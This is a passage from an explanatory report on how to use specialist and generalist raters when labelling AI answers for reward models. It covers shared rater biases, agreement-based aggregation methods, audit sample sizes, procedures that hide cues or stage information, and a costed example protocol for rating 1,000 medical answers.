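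Advice can distort raters' reported confidence. In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, both groups were more confident in correct diagnoses than in incorrect ones, but radiologists also tended to be more confident when they thought highly of the advice (a correlation of 0.43). Confidence collected after a rater has seen an automatic score may partly reflect trust in that score.

### Train a reward model on each group's labels

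The tests described so far measure the raters. To find out which group's labels train a better model, the developer can train one reward model on each group's labels and test both on the same verified items. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) used a design that a project could adapt to compare specialists with other raters. It took 10,000 comparisons from each of four collections, trained the same small scoring component, attached to the same language model, on each set, and tested all four versions on one set of comparisons. Their accuracy depended partly on how well the training comparisons connected with the test comparisons. Both groups of raters should therefore label the same pairs, so that only the labels differ. The test items also need verified answers, whereas this study took its test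 labels from another reward model.

The groups also have to supply the same number of labels per pair. If each supplies two, the developer could train on both or choose one at random, but should be careful about combining them into a single verdict. Jha tried five ways of combining labels on the MultiPref data, where the two experts disagreed about half the time. The share of pairs on which experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners ranged from 2.5 to 29.8 percent, depending only on the method used. Jha therefore recommends keeping every rater's individual labels. Two of the four collections Jha considered were unusable for comparing groups, one because it had discarded the raters' identities.

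Training settings can matter as much as the labels. When Kaufmann and colleagues trained standard reward models on MultiPref, two passes through the data worked better on MultiPref's own test items, but three worked better on a separate benchmark. The developer should fix the settings in advance or tune them separately for each group, and train each model several times from different random starting points.

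Training on smaller subsets can also show how many labels each group must provide to reach the same result. Kaufmann and colleagues found that one of their methods needed about 30 percent fewer comparisons than standard training to match its result on the separate benchmark. A similar analysis could show, for instance, that 6,000 generalist labels are as useful for training as 10,000 specialist labels, and a developer could then compare what each set costs.

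The result may differ from the comparison on gold items. As in the formal models, more accurate raters can still produce a worse reward model, either because their ratings reveal too little about the size of quality gaps or because their mistakes follow a pattern. If the specialists' reward model systematically undervalues short answers, patterned mistakes are the likely cause. To detect a loss of information about gaps, the test needs items with gaps of known size, such as answers with one, two or five planted errors, because a test of only which answer is better would miss the loss.

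### Why agreement is not a shortcut

All of this takes more work than computing how often raters agree. But a project that keeps the raters who agree most will also keep any mistake they share.

More elaborate methods can have the same problem. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the correct labels and each rater's error rates together. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the foundation for many later methods. The method starts with a guess at the correct labels, such as the majority verdict, and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to the raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

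Suppose three specialists and two generalists judge 100 items. The specialists all give the same answers, which are correct on 80 and wrong on the other 20 because of something they all learned. Each generalist is right 85 percent of the time on both groups of items.

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each specialist | 80% | 100% |
| Each generalist | 85% | 71% |

The specialists always form the majority, so the method treats their answers as correct. On the 20 items the specialists got wrong, it marks an average of 17 correct answers from each generalist as wrong. It then gives the specialists even more weight in the next round, and later rounds never correct the estimates.

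The Dawid–Skene method assumes that raters' errors are independent once the correct label is fixed. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examined what happens when AI models break this assumption. It used the method to estimate an upper limit on how often two models would agree on a wrong answer, but the actual rate can exceed that limit. *STABLEVAL* (2026) introduces a newer method that makes the same assumption, and notes that it may fail when raters have correlated biases or influence one another.

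These methods are still useful when the main problem is that some raters are careless or unskilled. *REALM* (2026) estimates raters' expertise while it trains a language model. On three sets of crowdworkers' labels that varied widely in quality, it beat the alternatives in every comparison, by up to 7.7 percentage points. In one set, half of the workers were barely better than chance, but the model reached 93.5 percent accuracy, close to the 96.3 percent it could reach with correct labels. It made no difference on a fourth set, which came from trained raters of similar quality. A panel of specialists may be more like the fourth set, with few careless raters and a greater risk of shared errors.

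*JABER* (2026) tries to allow for shared errors among AI judges. When the judges agree, it considers two explanations, that the label is correct or that the judges share a bias, and updates the probability of each as new judgments arrive. This is more cautious than treating agreement as proof, but Li and Cai showed that, for supervisors in general, some situations are impossible to tell apart without verified answers.

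### What a senior expert's check can detect

Many projects have a senior expert review a sample of each rater's work. This can't reliably reveal a bias that specialists share, because the reviewer usually has the same training and may share the bias. Even with an unbiased reviewer, the check needs a surprisingly large sample.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyze a simple model in which a rater judges a share η of items carefully and flips a coin for the rest. When careful people judge a pair, they don't all choose the same answer, so a disagreement with the reviewer doesn't prove that the rater was careless. The average rate of agreement with the reviewer is

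(1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how clear the comparisons are and how far the reviewer's preferences match those of careful raters. For a single pair, c is 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the chance that a careful rater prefers the first answer and q is the chance that the reviewer does.

If both chances are 95 percent, c is 0.81. A rater who is careful on every item then agrees with the reviewer 90.5 percent of the time, and one who is careful on only 80 percent of items agrees 82.4 percent of the time. Telling the two apart with the usual 80 percent power takes about 150 inspected items. If both chances are 70 percent, c is 0.16, the two raters agree with the reviewer 58 and 56.4 percent of the time, and telling them apart takes about 7,500 items.

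Liu and colleagues also calculated the best possible performance of any check, even one given the true probability of each preference. On three of four real preference datasets, reducing the risk of error to a reasonable level would require inspecting roughly 100 to 500 items per rater. The fourth required far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner. They note that a company that could afford to have experts inspect that many items could hire those experts as raters instead, but would then need a way to assess them.

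Their alternative is to show raters some items twice and compare each rater's two answers. They assume that even a careful rater has a small chance, δ/2, of answering differently the second time, so the rate of self-agreement is ½ + η(1 − δ)/2. With δ at 0.1, the fully careful rater agrees with herself 95 percent of the time and the less careful one 86 percent, so about 90 repeated items are enough to distinguish them. This method doesn't depend on how well a rater's preferences match anyone else's.

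Much of the advantage disappears if careful people often change their minds. If they contradict themselves on a quarter of items, the two rates are 75 and 70 percent, and the test needs about 640 repeats per rater. The model also doesn't account for a specialist who considers every item carefully but applies the wrong standard. Her η is 1, so she scores better the more consistently she repeats her mistake.

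## Rating procedures that counter the problem

If specialists are rating worse, a developer can often keep them and change the procedure, but the right change depends on why their ratings are worse. For example, hiding a model's name won't help a physician who dislikes plain language, and better training won't help a cardiologist who gets questions about skin. Few studies have tested these remedies on experts who rate AI output.

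| What goes wrong | Remedy | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant cues sway raters | Hide the cues and release other information in stages | Experiments with experts show that some cues matter; staged release is mainly a proposal |
| Raters follow an AI's verdict | Have them judge before they see it | In use with experts, but without a comparison with the reverse order |
| Raters are too sure | Give feedback, ask for a reason against the first choice, hold a structured discussion | Experts became more accurate on factual questions after discussion; the rest comes from other kinds of work or from argument |
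| Choices hide the size of quality gaps | Ask for strength of preference or infer it | Tested on real ratings, with mixed results |
| Specialists' tastes differ from users' | Specialists judge correctness, users judge clarity | Separate questions are in use; separate raters are a proposal |
| Items fall outside a rater's field | Route items by subfield and send contested ones to specialists | Simulations, and one project with two experts |
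| Specialists disagree on principle | Keep each label and its reason | Proposal |

### Hiding cues that should not matter

Removing a cue is the surest way to stop it from misleading a specialist. In *GANDR* (2026), a study of AI-written answers to legal questions, two people rated 120 answers through an interface that hid the system's name and an AI judge's score. They agreed almost perfectly, with a weighted kappa of 0.979. Since neither could see the judge's score, they can't have agreed so closely by both leaning toward it.

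A verdict can influence a rater even when she doesn't know where it came from. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists reviewed another reader's marks on mammograms. For half of the cases, they did not know whether the marks came from a colleague or an AI. Hiding the source keeps a radiologist's opinion of AI out of her review, but a mark can still draw her attention to one spot and away from another.

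Cues inside the answer are harder to remove. Software can convert every citation to the same format, but layout also affects how easily a user can follow an answer. A developer could have specialists judge correctness from a plain version and users judge clarity from the original.

### Releasing information in stages

Some relevant information does harm if it comes too early. For example, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint after the Madrid bombings. An official inquiry blamed circular reasoning, in which examiners let the suspect's print guide what they saw in the unclear print from the scene. According to *Biased and Biasing*, by Itiel Dror, the FBI's laboratory then put more emphasis on a "linear" approach, at least partly because of that finding.

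Forensic scientists call the general procedure linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first analyzes the crime-scene print on its own and records what she sees and how confident she is. She then sees the suspect's print and may revise her analysis, but only within limits. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that covers other kinds of evidence and puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first.

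A rater could follow the same order. A pharmacist would first write down what a safe answer to the question about warfarin and ibuprofen has to include, such as a clear warning about bleeding and a safer painkiller. She would then open and judge the answer, and only afterwards read a colleague's comments. Having the list would make her less likely to base her standard on a fluent answer. But she might also stick to the list too rigidly and mark down a good answer that takes a different approach. She should be free to change the list, as long as the software keeps the original.

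The evidence that context sways experts is much stronger than the evidence that staged release protects them. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* found that even random machine scores influenced people's judgments of faces. Staged release is a reasonable idea for people who rate AI output, but it still needs to be tested with them.

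### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The same logic applies when an AI system has already labeled or scored the item. For *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), the language-learning company Duolingo had people label what short sentences reveal about the speaker. "My wife is smart," for example, suggests that the speaker is an adult. One trained annotator per language judged the sentences independently before anyone considered a model's output. A senior expert then reviewed some of the items on which the annotator and the model differed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

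Gao and colleagues chose this order because studies had found that AI suggestions influenced people's labels. They did not test whether it improved their own labels. The order also did not remove the model's influence entirely, since experts had used a language model's analysis of earlier labels to write the guidelines.

The experts in the EduPanel study also scored before seeing the AI's scores, and they rarely moved toward a planted false score. But no one in that study saw the AI's scores first, so scoring first may not be the reason they rarely moved.

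Recording a rater's judgment before and after she sees the AI's output also lets the developer measure the AI's influence. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, physicians checked each X-ray for a collapsed lung and recorded a diagnosis, then saw the AI's markings and recorded a final one. A rating project that keeps both entries can count how often the AI corrected raters and how often it misled them. However, raters who know they will see the AI's output may take less care over the first entry.

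*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to ask for experts' own judgments. Two education experts helped improve the codebook that language models used to label tutors' remarks in math lessons. When the experts reviewed and edited an AI's proposed changes, the models' labels matched the experts' reference labels 53.7 percent of the time at best, compared with 53.1 percent when the AI made its changes alone. Agreement reached 64.9 percent when the experts instead labeled difficult remarks themselves and gave reasons, without seeing any model's label, and an AI used their work to write the codebook.

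The comparison isn't entirely fair to reviewing, because each expert spent about 53 minutes on reviewing and 169 on labeling, and always did the reviewing first. Still, having experts check an AI's draft added almost nothing.

### Making specialists less sure when they are wrong

Overconfidence tends to persist when people don't find out about their mistakes, so one remedy is to tell them. After a rater judges a gold item, the project can show her the correct verdict and the evidence for it, much as Attali did with new essay markers. The feedback should specify exactly what she missed, unlike the general criticism that backfired in Kang and Kim's experiments.

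If half of the feedback items contain errors but only a tenth of the real answers do, raters may learn to expect too many errors. The developer also needs separate gold items for testing, because a rater who has already seen the correct verdict can answer from memory.

Asking raters of AI output for a reason against their first choice is an easier remedy, but it is still only a proposal. A general instruction to look for opposing reasons may not be enough, since the chess players stayed fixed on their first idea even while they searched for a better one. A specific request may work better, such as requiring raters to quote the most doubtful claim in the answer they prefer and look it up.

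Structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting experts' estimates, is better supported by evidence. Burgman and colleagues asked experts to estimate each quantity in four steps: the lowest realistic value, the highest, the best guess, and how confident they were, from 50 to 100 percent, that the range contained the truth. Software then converted everyone's ranges to 80 percent confidence and displayed them side by side. The experts discussed these ranges as a group, then answered privately a second time.

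This method can be adapted to rating. Suppose one physician gives an answer 6 out of 10 and is 60 percent confident that the right score is between 4 and 8. A colleague also gives it a 6, but is 90 percent confident that the right score is between 5 and 7. If each physician's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the first has an 80 percent range of about 3 to 9, and the second has one of about 5.2 to 6.8. When these ranges are displayed, the group can see that the second physician is far more certain and ask why.

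Some of the improvement after discussion may have come from answering a second time, because no group answered twice without seeing other people's estimates. Burgman and colleagues also scored only the best guesses, not the ranges, so their results show that the experts' estimates became more accurate, but not that the experts became better at judging their own uncertainty.

The procedure took a whole group about two or three hours for five to ten questions, so a developer can use it only for the few answers where a mistake would matter most.

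### Recovering the size of the gap

When specialists nearly always pick the better answer, the developer can estimate how much better it is by asking them how strong each preference is or by inferring the strength from other data. Kaufmann and colleagues' training method, ResponseRank, can use either source. It groups comparisons whose measures of strength should be comparable, such as all those by one rater, and ranks each group from the strongest preference to the weakest. The reward model then learns to score the two answers further apart when the preference was stronger.

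Suppose a rater strongly prefers A to B and slightly prefers C to D. One reward model puts a gap of 2 between A and B and a gap of 1 between C and D, and another has the gaps the other way around. Both predict the right winners, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives both the same probability for the two choices, 0.88 × 0.73, or 0.64. ResponseRank instead calculates the probability of the whole ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of picks, strongest first, and adds a fixed item with a gap of zero at the end:

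P(ranking) = e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1) × e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1)

Here g₁ is the gap for the stronger preference and g₂ is the gap for the weaker one. The first model gets a probability of 0.49 and the second 0.22, so training favors the first. The 1 in each denominator comes from the zero-gap item, which penalizes a model that predicts the wrong winner.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals of preference strength on MultiPref and trained each version 30 times with different splits of the data. Using agreement among the four raters raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over standard training. Using the raters' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Response times did not help. The raters had also written justifications and answered other questions, which may have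 hidden any link between their speed and the strength of their preference. A project that asks specialists for reasons probably can't also rely on their response times to measure preference strength.

Using agreement among raters helps, but it may not help where it is needed most, with specialists who always pick the better answer. These specialists always agree, so their agreement can't distinguish strong preferences from weak ones. Measuring agreement also requires several ratings of each pair. The 30 percent reduction that Kaufmann and colleagues report is in the number of pairs, not the number of ratings.

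RewardBench 2 is also an indirect test, since it measures whether a reward model picks the right answer, not whether it gets the gaps right. Kaufmann and colleagues could measure the gaps only in artificial data, where they knew the true values. ResponseRank recovered those gaps better than standard training did, but the team did not test it in the full training of a language model.

For specialists, a more concrete question may work better than "slight or clear." For example, a physician could rate how much harm the worst error in each answer might cause. Even if two physicians chose the same winner in every comparison, their harm ratings could show that a wrong dose matters more than a clumsy sentence.

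### Separate questions for specialists and users

Raters who are asked only which answer is "better" must each decide how to weigh correctness against clarity. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a test for reward models that handle both images and text, avoided this problem. For general questions, three annotators first judged whether each of two responses was correct, then said which was better. If only one was correct, the pair became a test of correctness. The preference counted only if both were correct or both were wrong, so a pleasant style could not make a wrong answer beat a right one.

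In college-level subjects, specialists also checked the reasoning behind answers whose final choice was already known to be correct. They found enough flaws to remove 40 percent of the examples. This is a good use of expertise, because checking the answers against a key would have missed those flaws.

Yasunaga and colleagues gave both questions to the same people. A developer worried about a mismatch with users could give the clarity question to users, as Coyne suggests. Users don't always know whether they have understood, so a short test may be more informative than their opinion. For example, the developer could ask a patient who has just read an answer about warfarin whether she would take ibuprofen tonight. If she says yes, the warning has failed, even if she found it clear.

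If an answer wins automatically because its rival failed the medical check, and nobody asks patients about it, the reward model never learns that "elevated risk of gastrointestinal haemorrhage" confused them. Patients should therefore judge every answer that passes the check.

### Sending each item to the right person

A medical license is weak evidence that a physician can judge an answer on eye surgery. In *Thomson*, a Thomson Reuters report on AI models for legal and other professional work, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) advise matching raters to an item's sub-specialty and enforcing the match strictly. Their reason is that mismatched raters need more training and sometimes have disagreements that nobody can resolve. The best quantitative support for this advice is still Daniels-Koch and Freedman's simulation with artificial teachers.

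Specialists' time is expensive, so a developer may also want to reserve them for difficult items. He and colleagues found such items by having six language models from different companies label 6,595 remarks by tutors. They measured the models' disagreement on each remark with a formula from information theory:

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ 6

Here p is the share of models that chose a given label, and the sum runs over all the labels chosen. D is 0 when the models all agree and 1 when they choose six different labels. A five-to-one split gives 0.25, and an even split between two labels gives 0.39. He and colleagues used these scores to pick 120 remarks, 60 for each expert, so that each set covered many different confusions.

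The codebook based on the experts' labels and reasons beat one that the same experts had developed over six months (64.9 against 57.8 percent). The two experts' three-hour session came after the longer project and drew on what they had learned there, so the result doesn't show that three hours of work can replace six months. The study also judged both codebooks against the experts' own agreed labels. And since no expert labeled a random selection of remarks, it can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing contested ones.

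Routing by disagreement also misses any error that every rater makes. If no model or generalist flags a reply that endorses a user's one-sided story, the reply never reaches a counselor. The developer should therefore also send specialists a random sample of uncontested items. Gao and colleagues included about one agreed item for every two disputed ones.

### Resolving disagreement or keeping it

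When specialists still disagree after all this, the developer has to decide whether to settle on a single answer. Two workflows from 2026 aim to reach one. Chen and colleagues at Thomson Reuters first screen the guideline for common flaws, such as undefined terms or missing edge cases. Experts then independently label a small batch of deliberately difficult items, discuss their differences and correct the guideline. Next, they label the full set independently and discuss only the disputed items. If two experts deadlock, a neutral expert decides, so that the more stubborn one doesn't win by default. Chen and colleagues base this recommendation on experience, not on a controlled comparison.

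Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) also set a target in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. Experts at the evaluation company Forum AI revise their standards until two independent experts reach a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67. The experts reached 0.72 on whether an AI's answer about the news was politically neutral and 0.65 on which way an answer leaned. With 100 to 160 items per test, both estimates are too uncertain to show whether the true agreement is above or below the target.

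Goldfarb and colleagues accept that some experts disagree for good reasons, and call this disagreement "reasonable pluralism." They pass such cases to a larger panel and, if necessary, take a majority vote. They also acknowledge that a single label hides ambiguity that may matter, and that a different panel might have reached a different consensus.

A vote makes sense if the developer needs one rule and any sensible rule will do. It makes less sense if the disagreement is what the developer needs to know about. The raters' written reasons usually show which it is:

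| What the reasons show | What the developer can do |
| --- | --- |
| One rater missed a fact | Check the fact and correct the label |
| The raters read the instructions differently | Clarify the rule and relabel the affected items |
| The evidence doesn't settle the question | Record the item as uncertain |
| The raters have different professional values | Keep every label, or choose a policy and say so |

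The psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers belong partly in the second row and partly in the last. Averaging ratings doesn't settle a conflict of values. If one psychiatrist fears that a cold reply will drive a suicidal person away and another fears that a warm one will replace treatment, an average rating of 3 out of 5 represents neither view.

Some scoring disagreements are too small to be worth resolving. In *GANDR*, both raters gave 5 out of 5 to every answer that the AI judge had scored 4. Merging the top two scores raised exact agreement to 86 percent without changing which answers passed.

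A developer who wants a single answer should still keep the labels experts gave before any discussion. Agreement after a discussion partly reflects persuasion, so only the earlier labels show how reliable one expert is. In *FREA* (2026), a benchmark of whether proposed chemical reactions would work, two chemistry experts practiced on 50 reactions and settled their differences. They then independently labeled 759 others, with "uncertain" as an option, and the agreement statistic covers only those.

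Storing every label doesn't help if the training method ignores the differences between them, as happened with the reward models trained on MultiPref's individual labels. When raters disagree about values, the developer may do better to leave the pair out of training and write a rule for the chatbot, such as one telling it to present both approaches.

### A protocol for 1,000 medical answers

Suppose a developer has 500 medical questions with two AI answers to each. The panel sizes, times, pay and results in this example are illustrative. Real pay varies widely. Yasunaga and colleagues offered specialists $250 an hour, while contractors with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant subject earned $35 an hour in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026). Legal experts in *LexRubric* (2026) earned about $44 to $74 for each reference answer and set of criteria, and three of them worked on every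 item. The example assumes $200 an hour for physicians, $35 for generalists and $20 for patients.

1. **Practice.** Ten physicians from the relevant subfields and ten generalists each judge 15 other answers alone, then discuss them and clarify the guideline. The physicians' version leaves out the basic medicine.
2. **Correctness.** One physician from the right subfield and one generalist judge each answer. Neither sees the model's name, an automatic score or the other's verdict. The physician relies mainly on her knowledge, while the generalist checks each claim against reference works. Both record how sure they are and how much harm the worst error could do.
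3. **Second opinions.** A second physician judges the 200 answers on which the first two raters disagreed or were unsure, plus a random 80 of the other 800. She records a verdict before she reads the earlier reasons and sources, and may then change it.
4. **Discussion.** On 60 answers, the physicians still disagree or the generalist has found a source that contradicts them. Both physicians and a neutral third one score these answers privately, discuss them and score them again.
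5. **Clarity.** Five patients compare the two answers in each of the 350 pairs where both are medically acceptable, and say how strong their preference is. In another 110 pairs only one answer is acceptable. It wins, but five patients still take a short test of whether they understood it.
6. **Checks.** Raters also judge 100 gold items, half of them with planted errors, and judge 50 answers again some weeks later.

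In 25 of the remaining 40 pairs, both answers are unacceptable, and in the other 15 the physicians still disagree on principle about one of the answers. The developer leaves all 40 pairs out of training but keeps the physicians' reasons.

| Stage | Hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice (3 hours per physician, 4 per generalist) | 70 | $7,400 |
| Correctness (6 minutes per answer for physicians, 12 for generalists) | 300 | $27,000 |
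| Second opinions (6 minutes per answer) | 28 | $5,600 |
| Discussion (10 minutes per answer for three physicians) | 30 | $6,000 |
| Clarity (6 minutes per pair, 3 per single answer) | 202.5 | $4,050 |
| Checks (including 25 hours for physicians to write the gold items) | 70 | $9,050 |
| Total | 700.5 | $59,100 |

Physicians account for about a third of the hours and 77 percent of the cost. If two physicians judged every answer instead, their verdicts would cost $40,000, compared with $32,600 for the second and third stages here. That saving shrinks as more answers are disputed and disappears at about three-fifths. The stronger reason to include generalists is that they check answers differently, so they are less likely to repeat a mistake the physicians share.

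The 80 randomly chosen answers show roughly how much the first two raters missed. If the second physician finds errors in four of them, the best estimate is that 40 of the 800 undisputed answers contain errors, but the true number could be from about 10 to 100. The 100 gold items will likewise reveal only a large difference in accuracy between physicians and generalists.

A developer with less money should cut the discussion first. It costs $100 per answer, and the 60 disputed answers can stay out of the training data. The random second opinions cost only $1,600 in total, and without them the developer would have no estimate of how many errors both first raters missed in the real answers.
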